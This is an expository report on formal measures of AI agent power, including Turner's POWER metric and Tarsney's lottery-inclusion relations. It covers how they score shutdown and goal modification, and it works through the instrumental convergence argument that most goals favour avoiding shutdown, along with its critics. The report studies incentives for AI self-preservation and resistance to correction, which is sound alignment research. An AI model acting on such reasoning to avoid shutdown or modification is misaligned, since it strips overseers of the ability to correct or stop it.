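# Formal measures of power in AI agents, and how they count shutdown and modification

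## What a measure of power is for, and the example used throughout

An agent is a system that acts to bring about some outcomes rather than others, such as a chess program, a warehouse robot or a person. Its power is its ability to bring about a range of outcomes or achieve a range of goals, and a formal measure of power makes that idea exact. Someone using such a measure first describes mathematically where the agent is, what it can do there, and what follows from each possible action. The measure then assigns that situation a number, or at least ranks it against others. Researchers in machine learning and philosophy have proposed several measures, which do not always agree. Agents that someone else can switch off or alter are a hard case for all of these measures.

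### The claim behind the measures

Much of the interest in the power of AI systems goes back to *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), in which the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain tendencies unless their designers explicitly counteracted them. His favourite example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Being turned off would stop it from playing, so if it chooses actions by how well they serve its goal, it will choose ones that keep it running. The argument assumes only that the robot has a goal and some ability to foresee consequences, not that it fears death. Omohundro later condensed the argument in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016).

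The same reasoning applies to changes to the goal itself. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro imagined a malicious arsonist giving a book-loving agent the goal of burning books. By the agent's original goal, this is worse than a breakdown, because the altered agent would destroy books. He allowed some exceptions. For instance, an agent might add a desire for retribution to its goals and let others see it, because a credible threat deters attackers. He also argued that agents would try to acquire space, time, energy and matter, which help with almost any goal.

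The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, named this general claim the instrumental convergence thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) states that certain things raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. A final goal is one that the agent pursues for its own sake, and a convergent instrumental goal is one that is useful for achieving most final goals. Bostrom's candidates include survival and preserving one's present final goals. He thought that goal preservation was in a sense more basic than survival for software, because a program that can copy itself loses little when one copy stops, provided that something with the same goals carries on.

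Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. People usually have an instrumental reason to file their tax returns, but we wouldn't say they have a drive to do it. He also noted that the thesis has a limit, because knowing that an agent has reason to protect itself is not enough to predict which steps it will take.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that power plays little explicit part in either man's paper. Later writers focused on it because it seems to be what the items on the list have in common. An agent that is still running has some ability to pursue its goals, and money, energy or information gives it more. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, hypothesises that suitably intelligent agents that plan strategically will, by default, have instrumental incentives to gain and maintain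 power. If so, agents with very different goals, including goals that nobody meant to give them, may all seek power and resist both shutdown and changes to their goals. How well this hypothesis predicts actual agents' behaviour is disputed.

The claim that power is useful can be true merely by definition. Tarsney quotes the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who observes that if "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without giving anything up, then power is obviously useful and the claim is uninteresting. But if the word is left vague, the claim can't be checked. A formal measure defines power without reference to the agent's particular goal, so that one can try to prove or refute that agents with most goals would choose the more powerful position. Some researchers expected advanced agents to seek power, while others attributed that expectation to anthropomorphism. *Optimal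 Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) sought theorems about what the best behaviour looks like for most goals. The value of such theorems depends on how well they define power.

### Three things that "power" can mean

Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, argue that the usual case for worrying about power-seeking AI relies on an ambiguity, and they distinguish three notions.

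Resource control power is the ability to control resources that matter to humanity, including by allocating or withholding them. The President of the United States and the Federal Reserve both have a great deal of it. These resources include other people's decisions and movements. One of Jupiter's moons doesn't count because, although it might be crucial for some goal, it doesn't determine humanity's fate.

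Goal robust power is how well placed an agent is to reach a single fixed goal however events turn out. If two people are taking a bus to the airport and only one has money for a taxi in case the bus breaks down, that person has more power in this sense, even if the taxi is never needed. A chess player who takes control of the centre early also gains this kind of power, because the position will help against many different replies.

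With goal-agnostic power, the goal also varies. An observer who does not know the agent's goal counts the agent as powerful if they think it is likely to achieve that goal, whatever it is. Two observers with different beliefs about which goals are plausible can therefore disagree about how powerful the same agent is without either being mistaken.

The presidency shows how much these notions can differ. It ranks at the top for resource control, but Levinstein and Rushing call it only somewhat powerful in the goal agnostic sense, because the job hinders anyone who wants to play professional baseball or avoid the press. Whether it gives goal robust power depends on the office-holder's goals.

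The formal measures capture the goal-agnostic notion of power, or something close to it. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and Levinstein and Rushing cite them for the idea. Tarsney asks how wide a range of probability distributions over outcomes an agent can bring about, which leaves the agent's own goal out of the definition. Empowerment, a measure from information theory, doesn't refer to any goals. Leaving out the agent's own goal is sensible because the subject started with the instrumental convergence thesis, which is about agents whose final goals nobody knows.

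It also has a drawback. Levinstein and Rushing hold that resource control is the kind of power that matters most for human survival. They think an agent with goals would predictably pursue goal robust power, but find it much less clear that it would pursue resource control. They personally put the chance that an advanced system will seek power in a way that threatens humanity's existence at 25%. So a high score on a formal measure does not show how dangerous the agent is, since an agent alone in a large simulated maze, for example, may score very well and threaten nobody.

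### States, actions and rewards

Researchers usually model an agent's situation mathematically as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* divides the world into the agent, which learns and decides, and the environment, which is everything outside the agent. A state describes the situation at one step. At each step, the agent picks an action, and the current state and that action together determine the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that earlier history makes no further difference to these probabilities. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state.

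Rewards are numbers. In the version that Turner and colleagues use, every state carries one, and the full list of them, the reward function, represents a goal: the better a state is by the lights of that goal, the higher its number. The discount rate, written γ (gamma), lies between 0 and 1 and controls how much later rewards count. A reward one step ahead counts for γ times its face value, a reward two steps ahead for γ², and so on. The value of a state s under a given policy is the expected total:

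V(s) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ], with s₀ = s

Here R(s₀) is the reward of the starting state, R(s₁) is the reward of the state after one step, and E is the average over any randomness. With γ = 0.9, a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever has the value 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The optimal value of a state is its value under the best policy for that reward function, so it measures how well the agent could achieve that goal starting from there.

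A terminal state is one where every action leads straight back to the same state. An agent that enters it stays there, and the model keeps adding up that state's reward forever.

In these terms, goal robust power is roughly the optimal value for one reward function, since that value takes into account the accidents that the transition probabilities allow. Measuring goal agnostic power requires many reward functions, and the measure called POWER averages over them.

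### Shutdown and modification

In this report, shutdown means that the agent makes no further choices. The standard way to represent this in an MDP is a terminal state, which is what Turner and colleagues use. Tarsney instead uses decision trees, which are branching diagrams of choices and chance events that end in outcomes. In a decision tree, each strategy gives the agent a lottery, meaning a probability distribution over the final outcomes, and an agent that no longer exists has exactly one lottery left.

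The world carries on after a shutdown, so a terminal state still has a reward under every reward function, and under some it has the highest reward. For example, an agent whose goal is to save electricity might best achieve it by being off.

Modification changes an agent's goals, its abilities, or the way it chooses its actions, but the agent goes on choosing. An engineer might retrain the chess robot to try to win at draughts, remove its arm, or install a rule that makes it wait for permission before every move, even when waiting doesn't serve its goal. Some modifications serve the goals an agent already has. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to be strongly motivated to make their own algorithms more efficient, because the gain lasts as long as they run.

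Changed goals are difficult to handle because the standard models do not readily represent them. An ordinary MDP uses the same reward function throughout. Tarsney similarly assumes, explicitly, that agents are certain their utilities (the numbers that represent their goals) will not change over time. Anyone who wants to score a modified agent must therefore decide whether to use its goals from before or after the change.

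The overseer is the person or body that can shut down or modify the agent. An agent has exposure if someone else can shut it down or modify it.

### The example

The example has four states: a hub, job A, job B and an off state. The agent starts at the hub, where it cannot stay, and can move from there to job A or job B. Once it enters either job or the off state, it stays there permanently.

| State | Where the agent can be at the next step |
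|---|---|
| Hub | Job A or job B; also off, if there is a switch |
| Job A | Job A |
| Job B | Job B |
| Off | Off |

Suppose a goal gives a reward of 1 per step at job A, 0.4 at job B, and nothing at the hub or off, with γ = 0.9. The optimal value is 10 at job A, 4 at job B and 0 at off. At the hub it is 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the best policy goes straight to job A and the step spent at the hub earns no reward. Suppose a second goal, saving electricity, gives 0.2 at job A, 0.4 at job B, 0.9 at off and nothing at the hub. Under this goal, the optimal value at the hub is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 if the agent cannot reach off, and 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 if it can choose to go there. Most of the measures of power build on values like these, which each apply to a single goal and are not themselves measurements of power.

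Either the agent or an overseer can control the switch. If the agent controls it, off is a third option the agent can choose at the hub. If an overseer controls it, there is some probability that the overseer presses it while the agent is at the hub, and the agent then goes to off regardless of what it was about to do. The overseer might also modify the agent at the hub, for instance by replacing a goal that favours job A with one that favours job B, or by making the agent unable to do job B.

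Job A, job B and off are all terminal states by the definition above, because an agent that enters one never leaves. Only the label makes off a shutdown. The model's builder assumes that an agent in job A is still working and making choices too small for the model to include, while an agent in off makes no choices.

Adding a switch arguably raises the agent's power, because the agent can now end up in three states instead of two. If the agent controls the switch, it can serve every goal at least as well as before, and it can serve the goal of saving electricity much better. But the chess robot argument suggests that adding a switch lowers the agent's power. Being switched off seems as clear a loss of power as an agent can suffer, and an agent whose overseer can switch it off at any moment can count on less than an agent with no switch. A measure that only counted the states in which the agent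 might end up would give three whoever controlled the switch.

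## Averaging over goals: the POWER measure

Turner and colleagues combine the optimal values for many goals into a measure they call POWER. They start from what philosophers call the dispositional view, that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. A probability distribution over reward functions represents this range, and whoever uses the measure has to choose it.

### From one goal to many

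V*(s) is the optimal value of state s under a reward function R. Averaging V*(s) over reward functions drawn from the chosen distribution gives the average optimal value, E[V*(s)].

POWER optimises the policy for each reward function before averaging, so the agent follows a different policy for each one. In effect, the agent knows its goal and only the observer is unsure of it. If the agent had to choose a policy before learning its goal, extra options would help it much less.

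Suppose an observer thinks the agent at the hub is equally likely to have either goal from the earlier example, the one that favours job A or the one that favours saving electricity. There is no switch, and γ is 0.9. The optimal values at the hub are 9 and 3.6, so the average optimal value is 6.3.

Turner and colleagues see two problems with using this number as a measure of power. One is that it includes R(s), the reward for the state the agent is already in. Nothing the agent does now can change that reward, so a state could score well merely because many goals assign it a high reward. Turner and colleagues therefore subtract R(s).

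The other problem is that the total grows without limit as γ approaches 1. A reward of 1 at every step already adds up to 100 when γ is 0.99, so the measure would break down for very patient agents. Once R(s) is gone, the remaining steps have the weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which sum to γ/(1 − γ). Dividing by this sum turns the total into a weighted average reward per step:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

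At the hub, both goals give a reward of 0, and the factor in front is 0.1/0.9, or 1/9. Multiplying the values 9 and 3.6 by this factor gives 1 and 0.4, which are the rewards per step at the best job for each goal. The hub's POWER is their average, 0.7.

A state's POWER is at most the average, over the goals, of the highest reward each goal gives to any state. A state has this maximum POWER if the agent can move from it to any state in one step and then stay there. Turner and colleagues also prove that, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, a move that the agent can reverse in one step changes its POWER by at most 1 − γ. This bound is small for a patient agent, whose γ is close to 1, so such an agent gains or loses much POWER only through moves that are hard to undo, such as being shut down.

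### Scores for the example

To score the example, let each state's reward be an independent random number, with all values between 0 and 1 equally likely. This illustrative choice treats all states alike and keeps the arithmetic easy, but it is not an estimate of which goals real agents have.

An agent in the off state receives R(off) at every step, so V*(off) = R(off)/(1 − γ). Subtracting R(off) leaves γR(off)/(1 − γ), and multiplying by the definition's factor of (1 − γ)/γ gives R(off), whose average is 1/2.

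From the hub, the best policy goes to the job with the higher reward and stays there. The same cancellation leaves the larger of R(A) and R(B), so the hub's POWER is the average of the larger of two random numbers. For k numbers, the largest is below x exactly when all of them are, which has probability xᵏ. The density of the largest is therefore kxᵏ⁻¹, and its mean is

∫₀¹ x · kxᵏ⁻¹ dx = k/(k + 1)

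With two jobs, this is 2/3.

| State | Where the agent can settle | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| Hub without a switch | Job A or job B | 2/3 |
| Job A | Job A | 1/2 |
| Job B | Job B | 1/2 |
| Off | Off | 1/2 |
| Hub with k jobs and no switch | Any of the k jobs | k/(k + 1) |

The discount rate γ cancels out here, so these scores hold for every γ between 0 and 1 and in the limit as γ tends to 1. In most environments, the scores depend on γ.

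An agent that is off scores 1/2, the lowest score any state can have under this distribution, because an agent that ignored its goal and followed a fixed plan would still get an average reward of 1/2. The important quantity is how far a state scores above this minimum. The hub's two jobs put it 1/6 above the minimum, a third job would add another 1/12, and a tenth would add less than 1/100.

The off state also scores the same as job A, because the definition does not depend on which state is labeled a shutdown.

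An action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER. At the hub, neither job seeks more POWER than the other, and taking either one lowers the agent's POWER from 2/3 to 1/2. Agents with ordinary goals lose POWER this way all the time, since using one option means giving up others.

POWER assumes that the agent can find the best policy for any goal, which sometimes gives odd results. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but this hardly gives you the power to win the lottery. In an appendix, they define a variant that uses the best policy the agent knows. Their example has five terminal states, two of which the agent can enter only by finding one particular action among an astronomical number. With independent uniform rewards and no discounting, an agent that acts at random scores 1/2, one that can find the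 three easy states scores 3/4, and one that can find all five scores 5/6.

### What "most reward functions" means

The scores in the table depend on a uniform distribution over goals, which a reader could reject. Turner and colleagues therefore looked for comparisons that would hold in some sense for every distribution. To do this, they needed to define precisely when one state offers more options than another, and they needed a way to count goals.

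A visit distribution lists how many times a policy takes the agent to each state, discounting later visits in the same way as later rewards. With γ = 0.9, going from the hub to job A and staying there gives 1 visit to the hub and 9 discounted visits to job A. The policy's value is the sum, over all states, of the discounted visits to each state multiplied by its reward. The set of all visit distributions available from a state represents the agent's options there. From off, the only available distribution is 10 discounted visits to off.

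One set contains a copy of another if swapping the names of some pairs of states turns every member of the second set into a member of the first. For instance, the options at job B are a copy of the options at off, because swapping the names "job B" and "off" turns one set into the other.

They count goals by rearranging rewards. The goal that favours job A gives the rewards 1, 0.4, 0 and 0 to the four states of the example. These numbers have 12 distinct arrangements. Each arrangement is a reward function, and together they form the orbit of the original goal. The hub has more POWER than off whenever the better job has a higher reward than off, which is true in 8 of the 12 arrangements. Off has more POWER in the other 4.

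A comparison holds "for most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members support it as support its opposite, so an even split is enough. Turner and colleagues describe this as a vote that the favoured state cannot lose. Distributions over reward functions also have orbits, which contain versions of the same distribution with the states rearranged.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) measures the size of the majority. In its example from the video game Pac-Man, the character can end up dead, with a cherry or with an apple, and these outcomes have the utilities 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Two of the six possible orders make death the best outcome, and four make one of the fruits best. Under the paper's stricter definition, a comparison holds by n to 1 if every orbit has at least n members in favour for each member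 against.

### The theorems and the shutdown state

Turner and colleagues illustrate their theorems with an environment of eight states. The agent can go from the start state to a left room, a right room, or an off state, and it can never return to the start. Each room has an entrance and two inner states. In the right room, the agent can stay in either inner state or move between them. In the left room, it can stay in the lower inner state, but if it visits the upper one, it must return to the lower one at the next step.

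With independent uniform rewards, the off state has a POWER of 1/2 and the inner states on the right have 2/3. The lower state on the left falls in between, at 0.59 when γ is 0.9, because an agent that prefers the upper state can occupy it only every other step.

One main theorem is about keeping options open, and it holds for every γ from 0 to 1. It applies when the visit distributions available after one action contain a copy of those available after another.

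- If the agent cannot return to its present state after the alternative, the action with more options leads to at least as much POWER for most distributions over reward functions.
- If the agent can reach the states that lie beyond the two actions only by taking one of them now, the action with more options is optimal at least as often as the alternative, again for most distributions.

The reverse comparisons fail if the larger set also includes something outside the copy that is uniquely best for some reward function.

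Going right and going left meet these conditions. Swapping each state on the left with its counterpart on the right turns everything the agent can do on the left into something it can do on the right. On the right, the agent can also stay in the upper state. So going right tends to be optimal and to lead to more POWER, whatever the discount rate.

This theorem doesn't settle whether the agent should choose off over a room. To enter a room, the agent must spend a step at the entrance, where it cannot stay. If it chooses off, it goes straight to the off state and stays there. Renaming states cannot turn one of these histories into the other, so neither room contains a copy of the off option.

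The other main theorem avoids this problem by considering agents that maximise their average reward per step over an endless future, which corresponds to γ = 1. For these agents, only the long-run pattern matters, meaning the share of time the agent eventually spends in each state. Suppose one set of long-run patterns contains a copy of another, and the states in these two sets do not appear in any other pattern that could be uniquely best. Then, for most distributions, the best pattern is at least as likely to lie in the larger set as in the smaller one.

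An agent that is shut down stays off, so the off state provides only one long-run pattern. The two rooms contain three states where the agent could also stay forever. If a reward function makes off the best place to end up, swapping off's reward with that of any of these three states makes a room the best place instead. The three swaps give different reward functions, so in each orbit, the reward functions that make a room best outnumber those that make off best by at least three to one. Turner and Tadepalli therefore find that avoiding off is optimal for at least three-quarters of every orbit.

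This shows only where agents tend to end up, and an agent might still pass through a state without settling there. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that has no reason to idle forever at the centre of a room but may often cross it. But no agent can pass through the off state, because it leads only to itself. If the best place to end up is anywhere else, the best policy must avoid the off state.

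The same reasoning applies to Pac-Man. Being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while a living player can still reach thousands of other long-run patterns. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including many that are very different from the game's real score.

Reward functions favour the off state as often as any other single state where the agent could stay, and less often only when those other states are counted together. By the same count, most reward functions favour ending up somewhere other than, say, the upper state on the right. The result therefore depends on modelling shutdown as one state and continued operation as many. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) challenges this assumption by giving the inactive agent many states as well.

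The restriction to average reward also matters. POWER changes continuously as γ approaches 1, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER in the limit also does so when γ is close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues left open whether something similar is true of optimal actions. In his simplified account, Thorstad omits the average-reward result and claims that going right is better than shutdown for most reward functions at every discount rate.

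A small example shows that this is too strong. There are 28 reward functions that give 1 to six of the eight states and 0 to the other two. If γ is strictly between 0 and 1, seven of them make shutdown optimal but not going right, and only six do the reverse. Six of those seven favor shutdown because the state at the right-hand entrance has reward 0. With average reward, that state's reward no longer matters, so seven functions make going right optimal but not shutdown, and only one does the reverse.

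Optimal agents also do not always move towards the states with the most POWER. Turner and colleagues construct a case in which one move leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of only 2/3. The agent can settle in more places from the first state, but going there is a detour for most goals. With independent uniform rewards, the move towards less POWER has a 2/3 chance of being optimal. POWER averages how much the agent can gain under each goal, whereas a move's chance of being optimal depends only on how often it is best.

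### How much depends on the choice of goals

POWER can rank the same states differently under different distributions over goals. If an observer is certain that the agent wants to save electricity, off has a POWER of 0.9 and the hub without a switch has 0.4. With the even split between the two goals, off scores 0.45 and job B scores 0.4, so an agent that is off counts as more powerful than one doing job B. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this dependence, noting that off has the highest POWER of any state if the only possible goal rewards being off and nothing else.

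The theorems do not remove this dependence for any particular agent. They guarantee that a distribution that favours the off state shares its orbit with at least as many that do not. If rewards are independent and every state has the same distribution, rearranging the states changes nothing, so the orbit has only one member and the theorems give a definite ranking. For any other distribution, they do not determine which member of the orbit describes the agent someone has built. The count also gives every member equal weight, although some may be much more likely in practice, for example because designers try to choose good reward functions. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that it may still be hard to specify a reward function that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

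In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) draws a stronger conclusion from the theorems. He argues that an intelligent agent would very probably resist correction, because most possible goals conflict with human ones. This argument treats what is true of most possible goals as evidence about the goal an actual agent will have.

Thorstad objects to this step. He imagines an agent in the two-room environment that assigns a value of 3 to being off, 2 to each inner state on the left and 1 to each on the right, and so will shut itself down. Many rearrangements of its values would make it prefer a room, but it acts on the values it has. The number of rearrangements would matter if the agent could easily have had one of the rearranged sets of values, and Thorstad doubts that it could. He compares the agent to a person who would rather help an old lady across the street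 than rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to the person's options greatly increases the number of rearrangements that favour a crime, but it hardly makes the person more likely to commit one.

The objection is correct that a share of an orbit is not a probability, though this does not refute the theorems. But Thorstad's own optimism about the agent also assumes that a capable agent with reasonably good training would learn values under which shutting down is better than disempowering humanity. People who expect alignment to be difficult doubt this assumption. The permutation count supports neither side, because it depends only on the structure of the environment, not on how the agent was trained.

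## Comparing sets of available outcomes without averaging

Computing a state's POWER score requires choosing a distribution over goals and averaging over it. Tarsney avoids averaging by comparing the set of outcomes an agent could bring about from one position with the set it could bring about from another. He asks which of these comparisons predict the agent's choice when its goal is unknown. The drawback is that many pairs of positions can't be ranked.

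### Lotteries and random goals

Each strategy in a decision tree gives the agent a lottery, so each position in the tree gives it a set of available lotteries. There are finitely many outcomes, and at least three. A strategy may randomize, so any mixture of two available lotteries is also available.

The agent assigns every outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and follows the strategy with the highest expected utility. Only final outcomes have utilities, unlike the rewards in an MDP. There is no discount rate, and a detour doesn't lower the agent's utility unless the model treats it as part of the outcome.

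In the running example, the outcomes are job A, job B and off. Every lottery over them is a point in a triangle, with each corner representing one certain outcome. An agent at the hub without a switch can reach any point on the edge between job A and job B. If it controls a switch, it can reach the whole triangle. An agent that is off can reach only the off corner.

Tarsney represents ignorance of the agent's goal by a randomly generated utility function. The distribution it comes from must meet three conditions:

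- It is symmetric, so swapping utilities between outcomes never makes an assignment more or less likely.
- It is regular, so every region of possible utility functions that has any volume has some probability.
- It is almost surely non-uniform, so the chance that the agent values all outcomes equally is zero. Such an agent would in effect have no goals.

These conditions don't require the utilities of different outcomes to be independent, and they allow most outcomes to be good, or most to be bad, by the agent's standards.

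### Three relations and what they guarantee

Under the inclusion measure, one position gives at least as much power as another if it makes available every lottery that the other does, and strictly more if it also offers some that the other lacks. Interiority is more demanding because it requires the weaker position's lotteries to lie inside the stronger position's set and away from its boundary, so that the stronger position extends the agent's options in every direction. Permuted inclusion is more lenient than inclusion because it allows outcomes to swap labels before the comparison. The rationale is that an agent's power shouldn't depend on which outcomes it can bring about.

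Suppose a random agent chooses between two positions, tossing a coin if they are equally good. A relation is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position as the lower-ranked one. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked position, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. In each case, this must hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions.

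More power by inclusion is strictly convergent. The larger set can't be worse for any goal, because it contains the best lottery in the smaller set. It is also better for some goals. The larger set contains a lottery that the smaller set lacks, and because the smaller set is convex (it contains every blend of its members), a flat surface can separate it from this lottery. That surface corresponds to a utility function that rates the lottery above everything in the smaller set. Small changes to the utilities do not reverse this preference, so a region of utility functions shares it, and this region has positive probability by regularity. The agent may be indifferent for other goals, so the convergence is not absolute.

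Interiority removes the indifference. If the best lottery in the smaller set lies in the interior of the larger one, the agent can shift a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one without leaving the larger set. This improves the lottery for any agent that doesn't value all outcomes equally, so interiority is absolutely convergent.

Permuted inclusion is only weakly convergent. By symmetry, a random agent is as likely to prefer a set to its relabelled copy as the other way round, and adding lotteries to the copy can't make the copy worse. But the additions may not attract anyone new. In Tarsney's counterexample, an agent can go up to a fixed lottery or down to a choice between two:

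| Lottery | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down, first option | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, second option | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns the upper lottery into the first lower one, so going down gives strictly more power by permuted inclusion. But going down is no more likely than going up. Outcome 3 has the same probability in every lottery, so only the split between outcomes 1 and 2 matters. An agent that prefers outcome 1 goes up, an agent that prefers outcome 2 goes down, and the two preferences are equally likely. The second lower option benefits only agents that would have gone down anyway. Tarsney recovers strict convergence with a fourth relation, permuted interiority, which requires the relabelled lotteries to lie strictly inside the larger set.

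### The off state against the hub

The relations produce different results on the example. The last column gives the chance that a random agent prefers the hub to off, assuming no two outcomes have the same utility and counting an indifferent agent as half.

| Position compared with off | Inclusion | Interiority | Permuted inclusion | Chance of choosing the hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub without a switch | No ranking | No ranking | Hub higher | 2/3 |
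| Hub with a switch the agent controls | Hub higher | No ranking | Hub higher | 5/6 |

Without a switch, the agent at the hub can't bring about the off outcome, so neither set contains the other. Permuted inclusion still ranks the hub higher, because swapping the labels "off" and "job B" puts the off lottery on the hub's edge of the triangle. It also ranks off level with job A, as POWER did. Interiority can't rank any position above off, because a certain outcome is a corner of the triangle and never lies strictly inside any set of lotteries. An agent that likes the off outcome best gains nothing from having more options.

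Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* proves that a random agent is equally likely to prefer either of two acts if the utilities of outcomes are independent and spread symmetrically around a common mean. In the example, the agent therefore has a 1/2 chance of preferring to go to the hub and then job A rather than off, and the same chance for the hub and then job B. This is consistent with the 2/3 in the table, because an agent that goes to the hub can take whichever job is better.

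Permuted inclusion is sensitive to how finely the model divides outcomes. Thorstad raises this problem for Turner and colleagues, whose theorems relabel states in a similar way. He replaces the shutdown state in their two-room environment with Dreamland, a network of states for harmless activities such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but never leave it. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of each room, and the theorems then imply that most goals favour going there. One could reply that a sophisticated agent would see little difference between the dream states and value them about equally. Thorstad is quite sympathetic to this reply, but points out that it abandons the way of counting that made shutdown look unattractive.

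An agent in Dreamland is idle rather than shut down, because it still makes choices, but the problem also arises for an agent that makes none. If the model splits the off outcome into three, according to what the overseer does next, and gives each a probability of 1/3, the agent still has only one lottery. No relabelling can fit that lottery into the hub's set, which covers only two outcomes, so permuted inclusion no longer ranks the hub without a switch above off. If an agent values just one of the five outcomes, off is the better position in three cases out of five. The inclusion measure is less sensitive to the split, since an agent that controls the switch can still obtain the off lottery, however finely the model divides the off outcome.

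### Whether survival always adds options

Tarsney uses these relations to defend the old claim that survival helps with almost any goal. "With a modicum of idealization", he assumes that a surviving agent could obtain the one lottery left to a destroyed agent by doing nothing. Under inclusion, survival then always gives more power than death. Under interiority, it usually does too, unless the lottery that follows death lies on the boundary of the survivor's set.

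The idealisation fails if the world reacts differently to an agent that is off than to one that is idle. Suppose a running warehouse robot can do job A, do job B, or stand still. If its power draw falls to zero, a backup system sends two replacement robots, which do both jobs. Standing still doesn't trigger the backup, so a running robot can't get both jobs done, and inclusion doesn't rank running above being off. Permuted inclusion does, and if no two outcomes have the same utility, a random agent prefers to keep running with probability 3/4. But a robot whose goal is to get as much work done as possible would rather be off. Giving the robot its own off switch would restore the inclusion, provided the backup starts no matter who presses the switch.

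Gallow's distinction between small-world and grand-world decisions makes the difficulty more general. Two acts can lead to the same outcome in a small-world decision, but not in a grand-world decision, where outcomes record details such as which act the agent chose. He thinks real agents face grand-world decisions and may care about such details. If so, survival and death have no lotteries in common, and inclusion can't rank them. He also imagines an agent whose only goal is to destroy itself. That goal makes no sense in a model where idling and dying have the same result, so the idealisation excludes some goals that would count against survival.

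Having more choices can also conflict with staying alive. Gallow describes an agent that can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Other things being equal, a random agent that settles on a complete plan at the start is much more likely to begin with roulette, because many plans begin that way and only one begins with the safe option. If the game has a last round, Tarsney's relations rank neither option above the other, because the safe option guarantees survival while every plan that begins with roulette leaves some chance of both death and survival, so no relabelling makes them match.

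### The charge of triviality

Gallow argues that it is trivial to call power useful if power means the ability to pursue one's ends without any drawbacks. Power in that sense is useful only in the way that free birthday candles are, and nobody infers from the candles' usefulness that advanced AI systems will use them. If power instead means having more options, he doubts that it is always useful, since more options require more deliberation and may provoke resentment. He also argues that a thing's usefulness doesn't show that an agent will pursue it. Being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because of the time it would take and the chance of failure.

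Tarsney replies that his relations, unlike the definition in the first complaint, are defined without reference to the agent's own ends. He grants that the results for inclusion and interiority are elementary, but thinks they are informative, partly because they bear on what an agent would risk for more power. Suppose an agent can go straight to job B, or take a gamble that leads to off with probability p and otherwise to the hub. By inclusion, the hub gives more power than job B. If the agent's utilities are 1 for job A, 0.4 for job B and 0 for off, the gamble has an expected utility of 1 − p, so the agent will accept any risk of shutdown below 60%. An agent that likes job B best will accept no risk to reach the hub, but no agent would accept a risk to end up at job B instead of the hub. Where interiority holds, every agent with a non-uniform goal will accept at least a small risk.

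The results also cover more specific goals that people have thought convergent. An agent that receives free information can ignore it and act as it would have without it, so free information never shrinks the set of available lotteries. Money and energy extend the set in every direction, to the extent that they help with every possible end.

This reply answers the charge of triviality but not the point about costs. If the agent cares about time, "job A at once" and "job A after long deliberation" are different outcomes, so a larger menu no longer includes a smaller one. Tarsney accepts that real choices will rarely if ever satisfy inclusion or interiority, because most actions close off something that others leave open. He considers the relations useful approximations, like theorems about free information, which are useful even though information is almost never free.

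### Why no ranking covers every choice

Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions can be even weakly convergent. This includes the ranking produced by a less demanding measure he considers, which gives every position a number. For each set of outcomes, the measure takes the highest probability with which the agent can bring about some member of that set, then averages these probabilities over all the sets. In the example, off scores 1/2, the hub without a switch 3/4, and the hub with the agent's own switch 7/8.

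The proof compares two kinds of influence. With a veto, the agent rules out one outcome, and chance decides evenly among the rest. With a boost, the agent makes one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. For three outcomes, a veto leaves two with a probability of 1/2 each, while a boost gives one outcome 3/5 and the others 1/5 each. The best expected utility then depends on the kind of goal:

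| Goal | With a veto | With a boost |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome worth 0, the others worth 1 | 1 | 4/5 |
| One outcome worth 1, the others worth 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 |

Agents that are easy to please want the veto because it protects them against the one bad outcome, while agents that are hard to please want the boost. A distribution can be symmetric even if it includes only one of these kinds of goal. Such a distribution isn't regular, but regular distributions can come arbitrarily close to it. So if a complete ranking puts one position above the other, some permitted distribution makes a random agent almost certain to choose the lower-ranked one.

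The candidate measure scores the veto at about 0.69 and the boost at 0.65, which is the wrong order for agents that are hard to please. Averaging the best expected utility over independent uniform utilities also favours the veto, by 0.625 to 0.6, but that ranking depends on the distribution. Anyone who wants a score for every position must therefore assume something about the agent's goals beyond the three conditions, as users of POWER do.

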